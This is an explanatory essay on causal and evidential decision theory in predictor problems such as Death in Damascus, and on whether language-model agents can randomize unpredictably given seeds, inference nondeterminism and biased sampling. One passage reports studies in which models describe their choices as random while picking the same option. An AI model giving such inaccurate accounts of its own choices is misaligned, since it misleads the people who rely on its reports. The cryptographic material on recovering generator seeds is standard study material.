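If the boxes look equal, CDT permits a coin toss, but it also permits other ways of breaking the tie. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of an agent that takes whichever option comes first alphabetically. That agent complies with CDT, but a seller who knows its rule can leave B1 empty every time. The seller may also be able to prevent a tie. If B1 always contains an extra cent, for instance, it is not clear that a CDT buyer should still be indifferent.

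When Oesterheld posted the paper on a forum, a reader who teaches game theory argued for tossing a coin. He said that if he believed the seller could predict his choice with probability 0.75, he would toss a fair coin, and then she no longer could. He did not see how a buyer without that option fitted into standard game theory. Oesterheld answered that standard game theory is of little help with such buyers because they don't fit its usual models. CDT, as philosophers normally state it, requires randomizing only if the act of randomizing has good effects. He thought the reader had in mind ratificationism, a stricter version of the theory that does require randomizing.

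Others in the discussion asked how often an agent lacks a random device, since any phone can generate pseudorandom numbers. One answer was that an agent may have no time to toss a coin, or may face someone who can predict its generator. The second situation is normal for a program when the other side has its code and seed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe an offer that exploits a CDT buyer that has an unpredictable coin and would use it to break a tie. The seller watches the buyer decide. She might see the buyer take out a coin or, in a more futuristic version, detect the brain activity of someone counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". If she sees the buyer randomize, she empties both boxes. Otherwise she leaves them as she filled them, based on her prediction of which box the buyer would end up with.

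A CDT buyer now has a reason to avoid the coin, because tossing it causes the boxes to be empty. A buyer that tosses the coin and buys a box loses about a dollar, which is worse than walking away. Without the coin, the CDT buyer faces the original offer, where at least one box looks worth $1.50, so it buys and loses money on average. EDT and FDT buyers also avoid the coin, but they decline both boxes.

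A defender of CDT might object that no seller could observe whether the buyer randomizes. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think this is harder than predicting a choice. It may be easier with a software agent, since an operator can record each time the program requests a random number. Fresh randomness, meaning random bits that a physical source produces after the predictor has made its forecast or taken its copy, does not help against this seller, because she doesn't need to know how the coin will land. A seller who only predicts that the buyer will randomize, and fills the boxes accordingly, raises further problems.

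### Choices that survive knowing about them

Ratificationism adds to CDT the requirement that a rational agent make only ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable when CDT would still rank it best if the agent were certain to make it and updated its beliefs about the predictor accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent certain that it will take one box should expect the million to be there, and CDT then advises taking the extra $1,000 as well.

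In the Adversarial Offer without a coin, no choice passes the test. If the buyer knows that it will take B1, B1 is probably empty and B2 probably full, so it would rather take B2. Likewise, if it knows that it will take B2, it would rather take B1. If it knows that it will decline, the seller has probably filled both boxes, so the buyer would rather buy one.

With an unpredictable coin, the buyer can make a ratifiable choice by taking each box half the time. The boxes then look equally good, and better than declining, so the buyer has no reason to change its mind. It gains 50 cents on average. A mix of 60% B1 and 40% B2 would not be ratifiable if the seller's predictions also leaned towards B1, because B2 would then be the better buy.

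Ratificationism can also deal with unequal boxes. Suppose B1 always contains an extra cent, and the seller predicts each box as often as the buyer takes it. If the buyer takes B1 slightly more often than B2, B1 becomes slightly more likely to contain only that cent. The two boxes look equally good when the buyer takes B1 about 50.2% of the time.

The fifty-fifty mix protects the buyer only if the seller cannot predict the draw. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also works for an agent that expects others to predict it to some degree. Even with a truly random coin, the test fails again if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomize. A buyer that knows it will toss the coin should then expect two empty boxes and prefer not to buy. A ratificationist could insist that the decision to randomize is unpredictable, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply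 that one might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems can arise at all.

Another of their suggestions would protect a causal agent without a coin toss. The agent could use several sets of probabilities for the boxes, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for that option. B1 and B2 then both look like bad purchases, so the agent declines to buy either. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

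Such an agent would also value an unpredictable coin. At least one box always contains $3, so choosing between them with a fair toss gains it at least 50 cents on average under every set of probabilities it considers. But it would have to stick to the result, because after the toss it would reject the selected box by the same pessimistic test.

### Death in Damascus

In the Adversarial Offer the coin was free. A harder test of a decision theory is whether an agent who follows it would pay for a coin. The usual setting is an old story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo.

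Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death predicts people perfectly from a detailed record of the past state of the world and writes down in advance the city where he will look for each of them. The agent may stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. It values survival at $1,000,000 and a last night at home at $1,000.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
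| Agent stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $1,000,000 | $0 |

EDT and FDT both recommend staying. The agent should expect Death to be in whichever city it chooses, so it can save only the $1,000.

CDT has trouble recommending anything. An agent that expects to stay should expect to find Death in Damascus, and since CDT holds Death's location fixed, fleeing then looks better. Once the agent expects to flee, staying looks better. Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways this loop could end. The agent could go to one city while believing it had chosen the other. It could keep revising its beliefs until Death arrived. It could stop after some number of rounds and act on its beliefs at that point. Or it could use a source of pseudorandom numbers that Death can predict but the agent cannot, and settle into uncertainty about its own choice.

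The philosopher James Joyce endorsed a version of the last option in 2012. Let *s* be the agent's probability that it will stay, which is also its probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying looks worth 1,000,000(1 − *s*) + 1,000 and fleeing looks worth 1,000,000*s*. When *s* is 90%, staying looks worth $101,000 and fleeing $900,000, so the agent becomes less inclined to stay. The two are equal when *s* is 50.05%, and the agent can stop deliberating there. It is then slightly more likely to stay than to flee, so Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, which exactly offsets the $1,000 comfort of staying home.

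Causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do once it reaches this point. Harper held in 1986 that it should act as a chance device and choose each city with the probability it has reached. Joyce allows the agent to pick either city by an arbitrary tie-breaker. Neither answer saves the agent from a perfect predictor, because a program that uses a seeded generator or a fixed tie-breaking rule will do the same thing when Death replays it.

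Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent a truly random coin for $1. If the agent lets the coin choose its city, even Death is right only half the time. CDT values a toss at $500,500, which is half of the $1,000,000 plus half of the $1,000. But at Joyce's settling point, staying and fleeing each already look worth $500,500, so the coin isn't worth a dollar. It isn't worth buying under other beliefs either, because the apparent values of the two cities always add up to $1,001,000, so the better one is never worth less than the toss.

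An EDT or FDT agent compares having the coin with going without it, in which case it expects $1,000 and certain death. It would pay up to $499,500 for the coin, so it would buy it for a dollar.

A seeded generator is a partial substitute for the coin if Death cannot always replay it. Suppose Death replays the draw with probability *r* and otherwise has to guess between two equally likely cities. The agent then survives with probability (1 − *r*)/2. Switching to the physical coin raises that probability by *r*/2, which is worth $500,000 × *r* to an agent that values its life at $1 million. Even if *r* is 1%, the switch is worth $5,000. A secret key that kept the seed from Death would be worth the same.

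Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT's choice doesn't fit the agent's own beliefs. The agent knows that Death will find it wherever it goes, and that the coin would give it an even chance of living. But an agent following CDT compares the two cities by imagining that Death stays where he is while it goes elsewhere. It therefore values an ordinary choice as if that choice gave it at least an even chance of escape.

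### Dicing with Death, and a defence of CDT

The philosopher Arif Ahmed introduced the coin in his 2014 article "Dicing with Death", which presents it as a counterexample to CDT. In his version, a merchant in Damascus offers to sell the agent a coin toss for a small fee. Death has foreseen whether the agent will accept the offer but cannot foresee how the coin will land. The two cities are equally pleasant, and Death is highly accurate but not perfect. According to the blog post *Dicing with death*, the offer is attractive because a toss promises to cut the chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2.

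Ahmed values the agent's life at 10 units and calls the fee Δ. If the agent thinks Death is in Damascus with probability *q*, then under CDT fleeing is worth 10*q*, staying 10(1 − *q*) and the toss 5 − Δ. The first two add up to 10, so one of them is always worth at least 5. A CDT agent therefore rejects the toss at any fee above zero. EDT and FDT agents accept it if the fee is small, because an agent that doesn't use the coin almost certainly dies.

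In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares draw a general lesson from the case. They argue that CDT's hypotheses describe how things in the world depend on the agent's act but leave out how a prediction depends on the decision procedure it models. They offer FDT to fill that gap.

Lu (2018) defends CDT in *On Dicing with Death*. The paper is an undergraduate dissertation posted as a preprint, but it addresses the questions that matter most for a program with a seed. Lu accepts Ahmed's arithmetic and disputes the claim that buying the toss is the only rational choice.

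Lu's simplest argument is that nobody needs to pay for randomness. If the agent can reason its way into acting as a chance device, as Harper thought, it can randomize for free. It could also toss the penny it was about to hand to the merchant. This is a good reply if the free method is as unpredictable as the merchant's coin. Harper assumed that Death cannot predict any chance device, inside or outside the agent. But a seeded program cannot assume this about its own generator, so it might reasonably pay the merchant for a number that its copies lack.

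Lu next doubts that the story makes sense. A CDT agent that settles at fifty-fifty has no reason for the city it finally picks, and its choice looks random even to itself, so Lu asks how Death could have foreseen it. Death might have extrapolated from the agent's past behaviour, but meeting Death is a unique event, so there are no similar choices to learn from. Or he might have simulated the agent's thinking, using the same information and procedure, but Lu argues that the simulation would end where the agent's deliberation does, in a tie between the two cities.

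Lu's argument about simulation fails for deterministic software. Some step in the program, such as an alphabetical rule or a draw from a seeded generator, must break the tie, and a replay includes that step. The argument is stronger for people and for programs that receive input the copy lacks.

Lu also tries to explain away the intuition in favour of the coin with two penalty-kick cases. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's face and muscles during the run-up. The kicker should use the gadget, and CDT recommends it, because it stops the goalkeeper from predicting well. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is pointless here,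 since the goalkeeper has already chosen a side. On this view, Death is like the second goalkeeper, and people who want to buy the toss are confusing him with the first.

The second case is less clear than Lu suggests. If the goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut, kickers who leave the gadget alone score once in a hundred attempts. Those who use it score about half the time, because the shock picks a direction at random after the goalkeeper has made his prediction. That seems worth the scar. A causal decision theorist can still say, correctly, that each kicker who failed would have scored by kicking the other way. But kickers who reason like this before kicking also score once in a hundred attempts.

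Lu concedes that causal decision theorists would do badly in Dicing with Death if the problem is genuine and they cannot randomize for free. He blames the situation, not the theory, as CDT's defenders do when told that they leave Newcomb's problem poorer. That reply is weaker here because Death does not reward or punish any way of reasoning. He goes where he expects to find the agent, and the agent has just refused a cheap way to make that expectation wrong half the time.

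## How a language model draws its choices, and when the draw can be replayed

An agent built on a language model writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it normally selects each token by a weighted random draw. If its choice between two actions comes down to a single token, such as "stay" or "flee", that draw serves as a coin toss and requires no extra step. Death could still foresee the result if he could repeat the computation.

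### One draw, step by step

The model reads all the text so far and computes a score for every token it knows. Suppose only two tokens have a serious chance, "stay" with a score of 2.0 and "flee" with a score of 1.0. The program divides each score by the temperature, a setting that the operator usually chooses, and converts the results into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and temperature *T*, the first token's probability is

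e^(*z*₁/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*)).

Suppose a model gives "stay" a score of 2.0 and "flee" a score of 1.0. At temperature 1, "stay" has a 73% chance of being drawn and "flee" has 27%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4.0 and 2.0, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. A higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer together. At temperature 0, the program takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one.

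Next, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudorandom generator and chooses the option whose range contains it. At temperature 1, the range for "stay" is 0 to 0.73 and the rest is for "flee", so a draw of 0.80 gives "flee". At temperature 0.5, the range for "stay" extends to 0.88, so the same draw gives "stay".

Temperature changes the token probabilities but not the random number that the seed produces. Someone who has the seed can compute that number, 0.80 for example, and look up which token it corresponds to at any temperature. Raising the temperature makes the agent less predictable only to an opponent who lacks the seed.

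Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* tokens with the highest scores, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.7 and temperature 1, only "stay" would be left because its probability is 73%, so an agent that was supposed to flee 27% of the time would never flee.

### What a replay needs

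Like any seeded program, a copy of a language model can repeat the original's draw only if it has the same weights, inputs, settings and seed. It must also be at the same position in the stream of numbers that the seed produces, and its arithmetic must match the original's closely enough to give the same scores.

Position in the random sequence matters because every token uses up a number. The toy generator from the first section, started from seed 8, gives 5 as its third number and 12 as its fourth. Divided by 16, these are 0.31 and 0.75. At temperature 1, the first gives "stay" and the second gives "flee", so a copy that is one step off can choose the wrong action even with the right seed.

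If every input that could vary is recorded, only the arithmetic can still make a rerun differ. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that records these inputs and reruns an agent's steps to find out which one caused a failure. Shah observed that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly. An exact match isn't guaranteed for models on a provider's servers, so for those the tool reports how often the rerun produces the same action.

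### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers round the results of most sums, so the order of the additions can matter. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Running a language model involves sums of very many terms, and the graphics processor (GPU) that usually does this work splits them into parts.

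Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order of addition changes on a server. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split a sum depends on the size of the batch. Server load can therefore change the last digits of a user's scores. The calculations a model performs when it answers contain no step that depends on which of the chip's parallel units finishes first, and the same batch gives the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed the variation on those units finishing in an unpredictable order.

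To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 continued with "New York City".

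The lab then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix made the software slower. In the lab's test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this fix the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the lab's version (42 seconds instead of 26). One test produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials without the fix, but with it, each test gave the same output every time.

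SGLang also gives each request its own seed, which makes replay possible above temperature 0. It uses the seed to compute a noise value for each token, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise is −0.19 for "stay" and 1.03 for "flee", the totals are 1.81 and 2.03, so SGLang picks "flee". The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so SGLang picks each token with its softmax probability, but the same input and seed always give the same token.

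At first, SGLang could do this only for simpler model designs, and its developers recommended it mainly for debugging. It also slowed every request in the batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, served 11 requests at once, one of which needed a repeatable answer. SGLang produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode and 415 in its deterministic mode, while their own system produced 911. Their system generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes the tokens of the request that needs a repeatable answer in fixed-size groups. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests in their tests never needed a correction.

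Researchers have since found other ways to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary fast routines and pads batches to a fixed shape, because most of these routines treat a token the same way wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment and protects only the requests that need it. *Detent* (2026) claims in its subtitle that its server is unaffected by batch size and runs at close to normal speed. *Vosti* (2026) points out that, in addition to the arithmetic matching, the scheduler and the cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, must give the routines the same input each time.

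A copy on different hardware can diverge too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 and found that its accuracy varied by up to 9% when they changed the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. They reduced this variation by storing the weights in the usual 16-bit format but calculating in 32 bits to limit rounding error.

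### Seeds and temperatures on hosted services

Most people use a large model through a provider and can control only what the provider allows. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed field and a "fingerprint" that helps users notice when the system behind the model has changed, but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

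Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) could set it for OpenAI's GPT-4o but not for its reasoning model o4-mini. Shah (2026) wrote that current frontier models may not accept a temperature. Yet in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report running seven hosted models at temperature 1.0, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Support differs between models and may change with an update, so anyone who depends on the temperature setting has to check the documentation for the exact model.

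Even if a service doesn't let customers set a random seed, its provider can record the random numbers it uses. The provider may therefore be able to replay an agent's choices easily, even when another customer cannot replay them at all.

### Rounding noise is a poor coin

Noise that an agent's server adds, and that a copy doesn't share, does very little to protect a single draw from replay. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Results were similar across the four models and four types of chip they compared.

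The softmax formula explains why the variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. If rounding changes a token's score by a small amount *d*, its probability *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. When *d* is 0.01, a probability of 50% changes by about 0.25 percentage points and one of 99% by about 0.01.

A copy that has the seed compares the same random number with a slightly different boundary. If "stay" ends at 0.731 in the original and at 0.729 in the copy, their choices differ only when the number falls between these values, which happens on average once in 500 draws. Even if the boundary moved by five percentage points, Bob would call Alice's fair toss correctly 95% of the time, and she would lose an average of 90 cents a round.

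An agent that writes a page of reasoning before it acts is harder to replay, because one changed token becomes part of the input for every later token. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again in changing batches. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, no answer appeared in more than 78 of the 1,000 runs, so two of those runs would rarely agree word for word. But Bob only needs to match the action, not the words, so he can run his copy a hundred times and bet on the action that comes up most.

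When the action does change with the wording, the noise protects Alice, but she has no control over the odds. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order and change the answer at temperature 0. An agent that relied on such near-ties would be randomizing with odds that depend on how busy the server is. In the Feynman experiment, the odds were 124 to 1.

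The operator can also remove the noise by switching on a deterministic mode or by recording the whole batch and running it again. Alice might not know the operator has done this.

### The case for keeping variability

Joshi and colleagues object to efforts to make models deterministic. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, so a single fixed answer to each prompt hides how often the model would fail. Variety can also improve results. In a method called self-consistency, a model works through a problem several times and takes the most common answer, which helps only if the attempts differ. They prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, in which repeated runs give each answer with the same frequency but don't necessarily produce the same text.

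This is a good argument against judging a model by one run at temperature 0. It is weaker against replay, because a server that uses a separate seed for each request can give different answers to different seeds and repeat any of them later. Gond and colleagues agree that creative work benefits from variety, and their system makes repeatable answers optional for each request.

An agent that faces a predictor needs stable frequencies to carry out a mixed strategy, but identical outputs help the predictor.

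### Do models randomize in the proportions they intend?

An agent can lose money because its probabilities are wrong, even if nobody can replay its draws. Zheng and colleagues asked seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times in each of several languages and let them output only the result. A real coin gives 18 to 32 heads (36% to 64%) in about 97% of such runs. In English, GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, Grok 4 Fast 34% and Qwen 3.6 Plus 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same side almost every time.

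The share of heads depended heavily on the language of the request. In Chinese, GPT 5.1 gave 54% heads and Grok 4 Fast 52%, both consistent with a fair coin, while Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 32% to 74%. An operator who tests an agent in one language can't assume the result holds in another.

The models did no better with numbers. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number every time, and most of the others favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7. Zheng and colleagues rate most of the models nearly perfect at making up four-digit PINs, but 50 attempts cannot show whether a model chooses evenly among the 10,000 possibilities. They also found that models with higher public ratings tended to be less random, although seven models are too few to establish a trend.

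A higher temperature would bring the model's coin flips closer to even but never make them fair, because heads would remain the more likely token. A model that gives heads 84% of the time at temperature 1 would still give it about 70% of the time at temperature 2. Getting down to 55% would take a temperature of about 8, which would also make the rest of the model's text close to random.

Training may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* compared how often numbers repeat in lists of ten random integers from five versions of Llama 3.1. The version with only its initial training produced lists by far the closest to real random draws, and it also did best in the rock-paper-scissors games.

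Models can also describe their choices as random when they are not. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, made models choose between two groups of people. Most models that said they had picked at random kept picking the same group, and instructions to answer randomly changed little. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, and the models struggled to generate numbers that followed them.

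### Choosing the mix and carrying it out

In a game, a player must first work out the right probabilities, and matching pennies with unequal prizes shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Alice wins $3 if both coins show heads and $1 if both show tails, Bob wins $1 if they differ, and nobody pays anything for losing. Alice should still toss a fair coin, even though heads has the larger prize, because Bob could take advantage of any bias. If she showed heads more often, for example, he would show tails more often. Bob should show heads only a quarter of the time, rather than half the time as he would with equal prizes. Alice then averages 75 cents whichever side she shows. If she always showed heads to try for the $3, Bob would always show tails and she would get nothing.

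*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a game of this kind and found that, left to themselves, they played nearly pure strategies. Their choices varied with the size of their own prize and the order in which the prompt listed the options. Letting them reason first did not solve the problem. When given probabilities to follow, they usually chose the more likely action. When they could see their past choices, they alternated, filled quotas or repeated themselves instead of drawing independently. After seeing relatively few choices, an opponent could find a reply that earned more than its equilibrium payoff.

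*Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models could work out the correct mix for such a game but failed to follow it. When the researchers described nearly the same game differently, the models were much less likely to consider the mixed strategy. They tried to guess what the opponent was thinking, and their choices became erratic.

Some models don't recognize when they should randomize. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested five models under different prompts. The stronger ones randomized more when the prompt stated that the equilibrium was to choose every option with equal probability, but the ability was neither consistent nor robust. An agent could thus fail because it doesn't recognize the need to randomize, picks the wrong odds, or can't produce the odds it has picked.

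### Making a coin out of text

Misaki and Akiba, of the Japanese company Sakana AI, devised a prompt that lets a model choose with the right odds without outside help. With their prompt, the model first writes a random string of characters and then turns the string into a choice, usually with arithmetic. Suppose it has to pick heads 30% of the time and writes "k7Qz". The standard character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the choice is tails.

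This can work even if the model favours some characters. Suppose the model simulates a fair coin toss by checking whether the sum of the character codes is odd or even, and each code is even 60% of the time. With one character, the odds are off by 10 percentage points. With two characters the error falls to 2 points, and with four it falls to less than a tenth of a point. If each code is even 90% of the time, the model needs about 20 characters to get within one point. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for characters chosen independently. For characters that depend on earlier ones, they prove a similar result for a more elaborate calculation.

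They tested five models on five sets of odds, asking for 100 choices per test and repeating each test ten times. The table gives, for two of the models, the study's measure of the distance between the target odds and the observed frequencies, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, but even a real random number generator doesn't reach zero, because 100 draws rarely match the odds exactly.

| Target odds | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, random string | DeepSeek-R1, ordinary prompt | DeepSeek-R1, random string | Pseudorandom generator |
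|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Heads 30%, tails 70% | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, a third each | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Rock 10%, paper 20%, scissors 70% | 113.1 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one at 36%, the rest at 8% | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o's score of 117.3 in the second row is exactly what a model would get by answering tails every time. With the string, GPT-4o came much closer to 30% heads. The method improved the result in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and odds. The exception was a fair coin toss by a model that was already doing well.

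The string method also helped in rock-paper-scissors, where DeepSeek-R1 played 100 rounds against each of ten strong programs that looked for patterns in both sides' past moves. With it, the model's average score was close to zero, as an even mix of moves should give. The model lost when the prompt simply asked for random moves, and lost heavily when the prompt left it free to choose.

Models with fewer than about 8 billion weights often get the method's arithmetic wrong. A model may also use only the first character of the string, which brings the bias back. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) finds systematic biases in the strings that models write, calls a single string fundamentally unreliable as a source of randomness, and proposes comparing two. The long-string calculation above suggests that these biases matter less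 if the model uses the whole string, provided the characters are close to independent.

None of this prevents a replay. The pattern-seeking programs had only the moves to work from, but a copy of the model given the same input and seed would have written the same string. This dependence is clearest at temperature 0. Misaki and Akiba had a model write 100 strings in a row at that setting and found that the strings became more complex as the model reasoned for longer. Although the strings looked more random, anyone who ran the same computation would get exactly the same characters.

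### Calling an outside generator

The usual alternative is for the model to write code that draws the number, or to call a tool that does. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, every model that had such a tool closely followed the odds it was given. In the game itself, some still failed to choose the equilibrium odds, so a random number generator can correct the draw without ensuring that the model chooses the right probabilities. Where the right odds are known, the paper recommends giving the model both the odds and the generator.

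*Mutual Debiasing* objects that a model that needs outside code to draw a simple random number has learned only the vocabulary of probability. This is a reasonable criticism of the model's abilities, but an agent that has to protect its money has no reason to draw without outside code unless calling that code is too slow or expensive. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) considers the overhead prohibitive for agents that must make many draws in sequence.

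That paper also identifies a problem in code that models write for themselves. Such code commonly sets a fixed seed, as programmers do to get repeatable results. If the agent runs the code afresh for every decision, the generator restarts and gives the same number every time. Alice may believe that she is tossing a fair coin while she shows heads in every round, and Bob can exploit her without a copy of anything. Asking her to vary the seed doesn't solve the problem, because she then has to choose seeds at random. Models do this badly, and the number they pick most is often 42. Gond and colleagues note that many programmers also use 42 as their seed, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so it would be a sensible first guess for predicting the draw.

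With a properly varied seed, the outside call gives better odds than the model's own pick, but it is just as easy to replay if Bob's copy includes the tool and its seed. If the reply comes from somewhere the copy cannot reach, Bob has to wait for it. A log of the reply would let him reproduce Alice's choice, but only after she has shown her coin. Shah's tool uses a log in this way when it looks for the cause of a failure.

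## Pseudorandom numbers and true randomness

Suppose Bob has a copy of Alice's program and inputs but not her seed, and he can see her past moves. Whether he can work out the seed depends on her generator, the length of the seed and how much computing power he has.

### Generators that only look random

With the toy generator from the first section, Bob needs to see only one number. If it is 8, he applies the rule once and knows that 11 comes next.

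The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura developed in 1997, is a much better generator, and several programming languages use it by default. It produces 32-bit numbers, and its sequence repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 of them. Over that cycle, every possible run of 623 numbers occurs equally often, except the run of all zeros, which occurs one time fewer.

These statistics don't protect Alice. The generator's internal state consists of 624 numbers, and each output is a scrambled copy of one of them. Anyone can undo the scrambling, so Bob can work out the whole state from 624 consecutive outputs and then predict every later one. If he sees only heads or tails, he learns one bit (binary digit) of each output. That bit is 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of certain bits in the state is even or odd, so after about 20,000 tosses he has enough equations to solve for the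 state on an ordinary computer.

The designers made the output pass a range of statistical tests, but Bob can use a method that is not one of those tests. The binary string that Pavlovic and colleagues constructed has the same weakness.

### The cryptographic definition

Cryptographers require the output to pass every test that anyone could run in a reasonable time. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, give the exact definition. Let *G* be a generator that quickly turns a short random seed into a string of *n* bits. A test *C* is any procedure that reads *n* bits and answers yes or no. *G* is a cryptographic pseudorandom generator if every efficient test satisfies

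|Pr[*C* says yes to *G*'s output] − Pr[*C* says yes to random bits]| < 1/*n*ᶜ

for every positive constant *c*, once *n* is large enough. A test is efficient if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. In other words, no efficient test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage.

An equivalent definition requires that no efficient method can guess bit *i* of the output from the first *i* − 1 bits with a probability above 1/2 + 1/*n*ᶜ. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that the two definitions are equivalent. If Bob has a good predictor, he can use it as a test by checking whether it guesses a particular bit correctly. It will be right half the time on coin tosses and more often on the generator's output.

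Conversely, if a test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses, Bob can use it to guess one of the generator's bits from the earlier ones with better than even odds. Suppose he starts with a string of *n* coin tosses and replaces them from the left, one at a time, with the generator's bits. The test accepts the first and last strings at different rates, so at one of the *n* steps the rate must change by at least 1/*n* of the total difference. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one bit came from the generator or from a coin, so the test's result carries some information about that bit.

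The prediction version describes Bob's position in matching pennies. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, state it with fixed limits on program size and running time. If no program within those limits can guess the next bit with probability above 1/2 + ε, then a Bob under the same limits gains at most 2ε dollars a round on average. When ε is one in a million, that is at most two dollars per million rounds.

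Nobody has proved that cryptographically secure pseudorandom generators exist. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 that they exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a common candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator built from a one-way function *f* that rearranges a set of numbers. Alice starts from a secret number and applies *f* repeatedly, keeping every result. She then takes one bit from each result, beginning with the last. The bit records whether the sum of some of the result's binary digits is odd or even, and a second secret number determines which digits to add. Anyone who had one result could easily compute the later ones, but Alice uses them in reverse order, so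 Bob would have to run *f* backwards to predict her next move.

### Searching for the seed

Even an ideal generator fails if the seed is too short. A 32-bit seed has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion. Bob can run Alice's program with each of them and cross out the seeds that don't reproduce her moves.

Each fair toss Bob observes rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 30 tosses about four are left on average, and after 32 about one. After 42 tosses there is about one chance in a thousand that any wrong seed is left, and Bob can win every round from then on. A computer that checks 10 million seeds a second gets through all 4.3 billion in about seven minutes.

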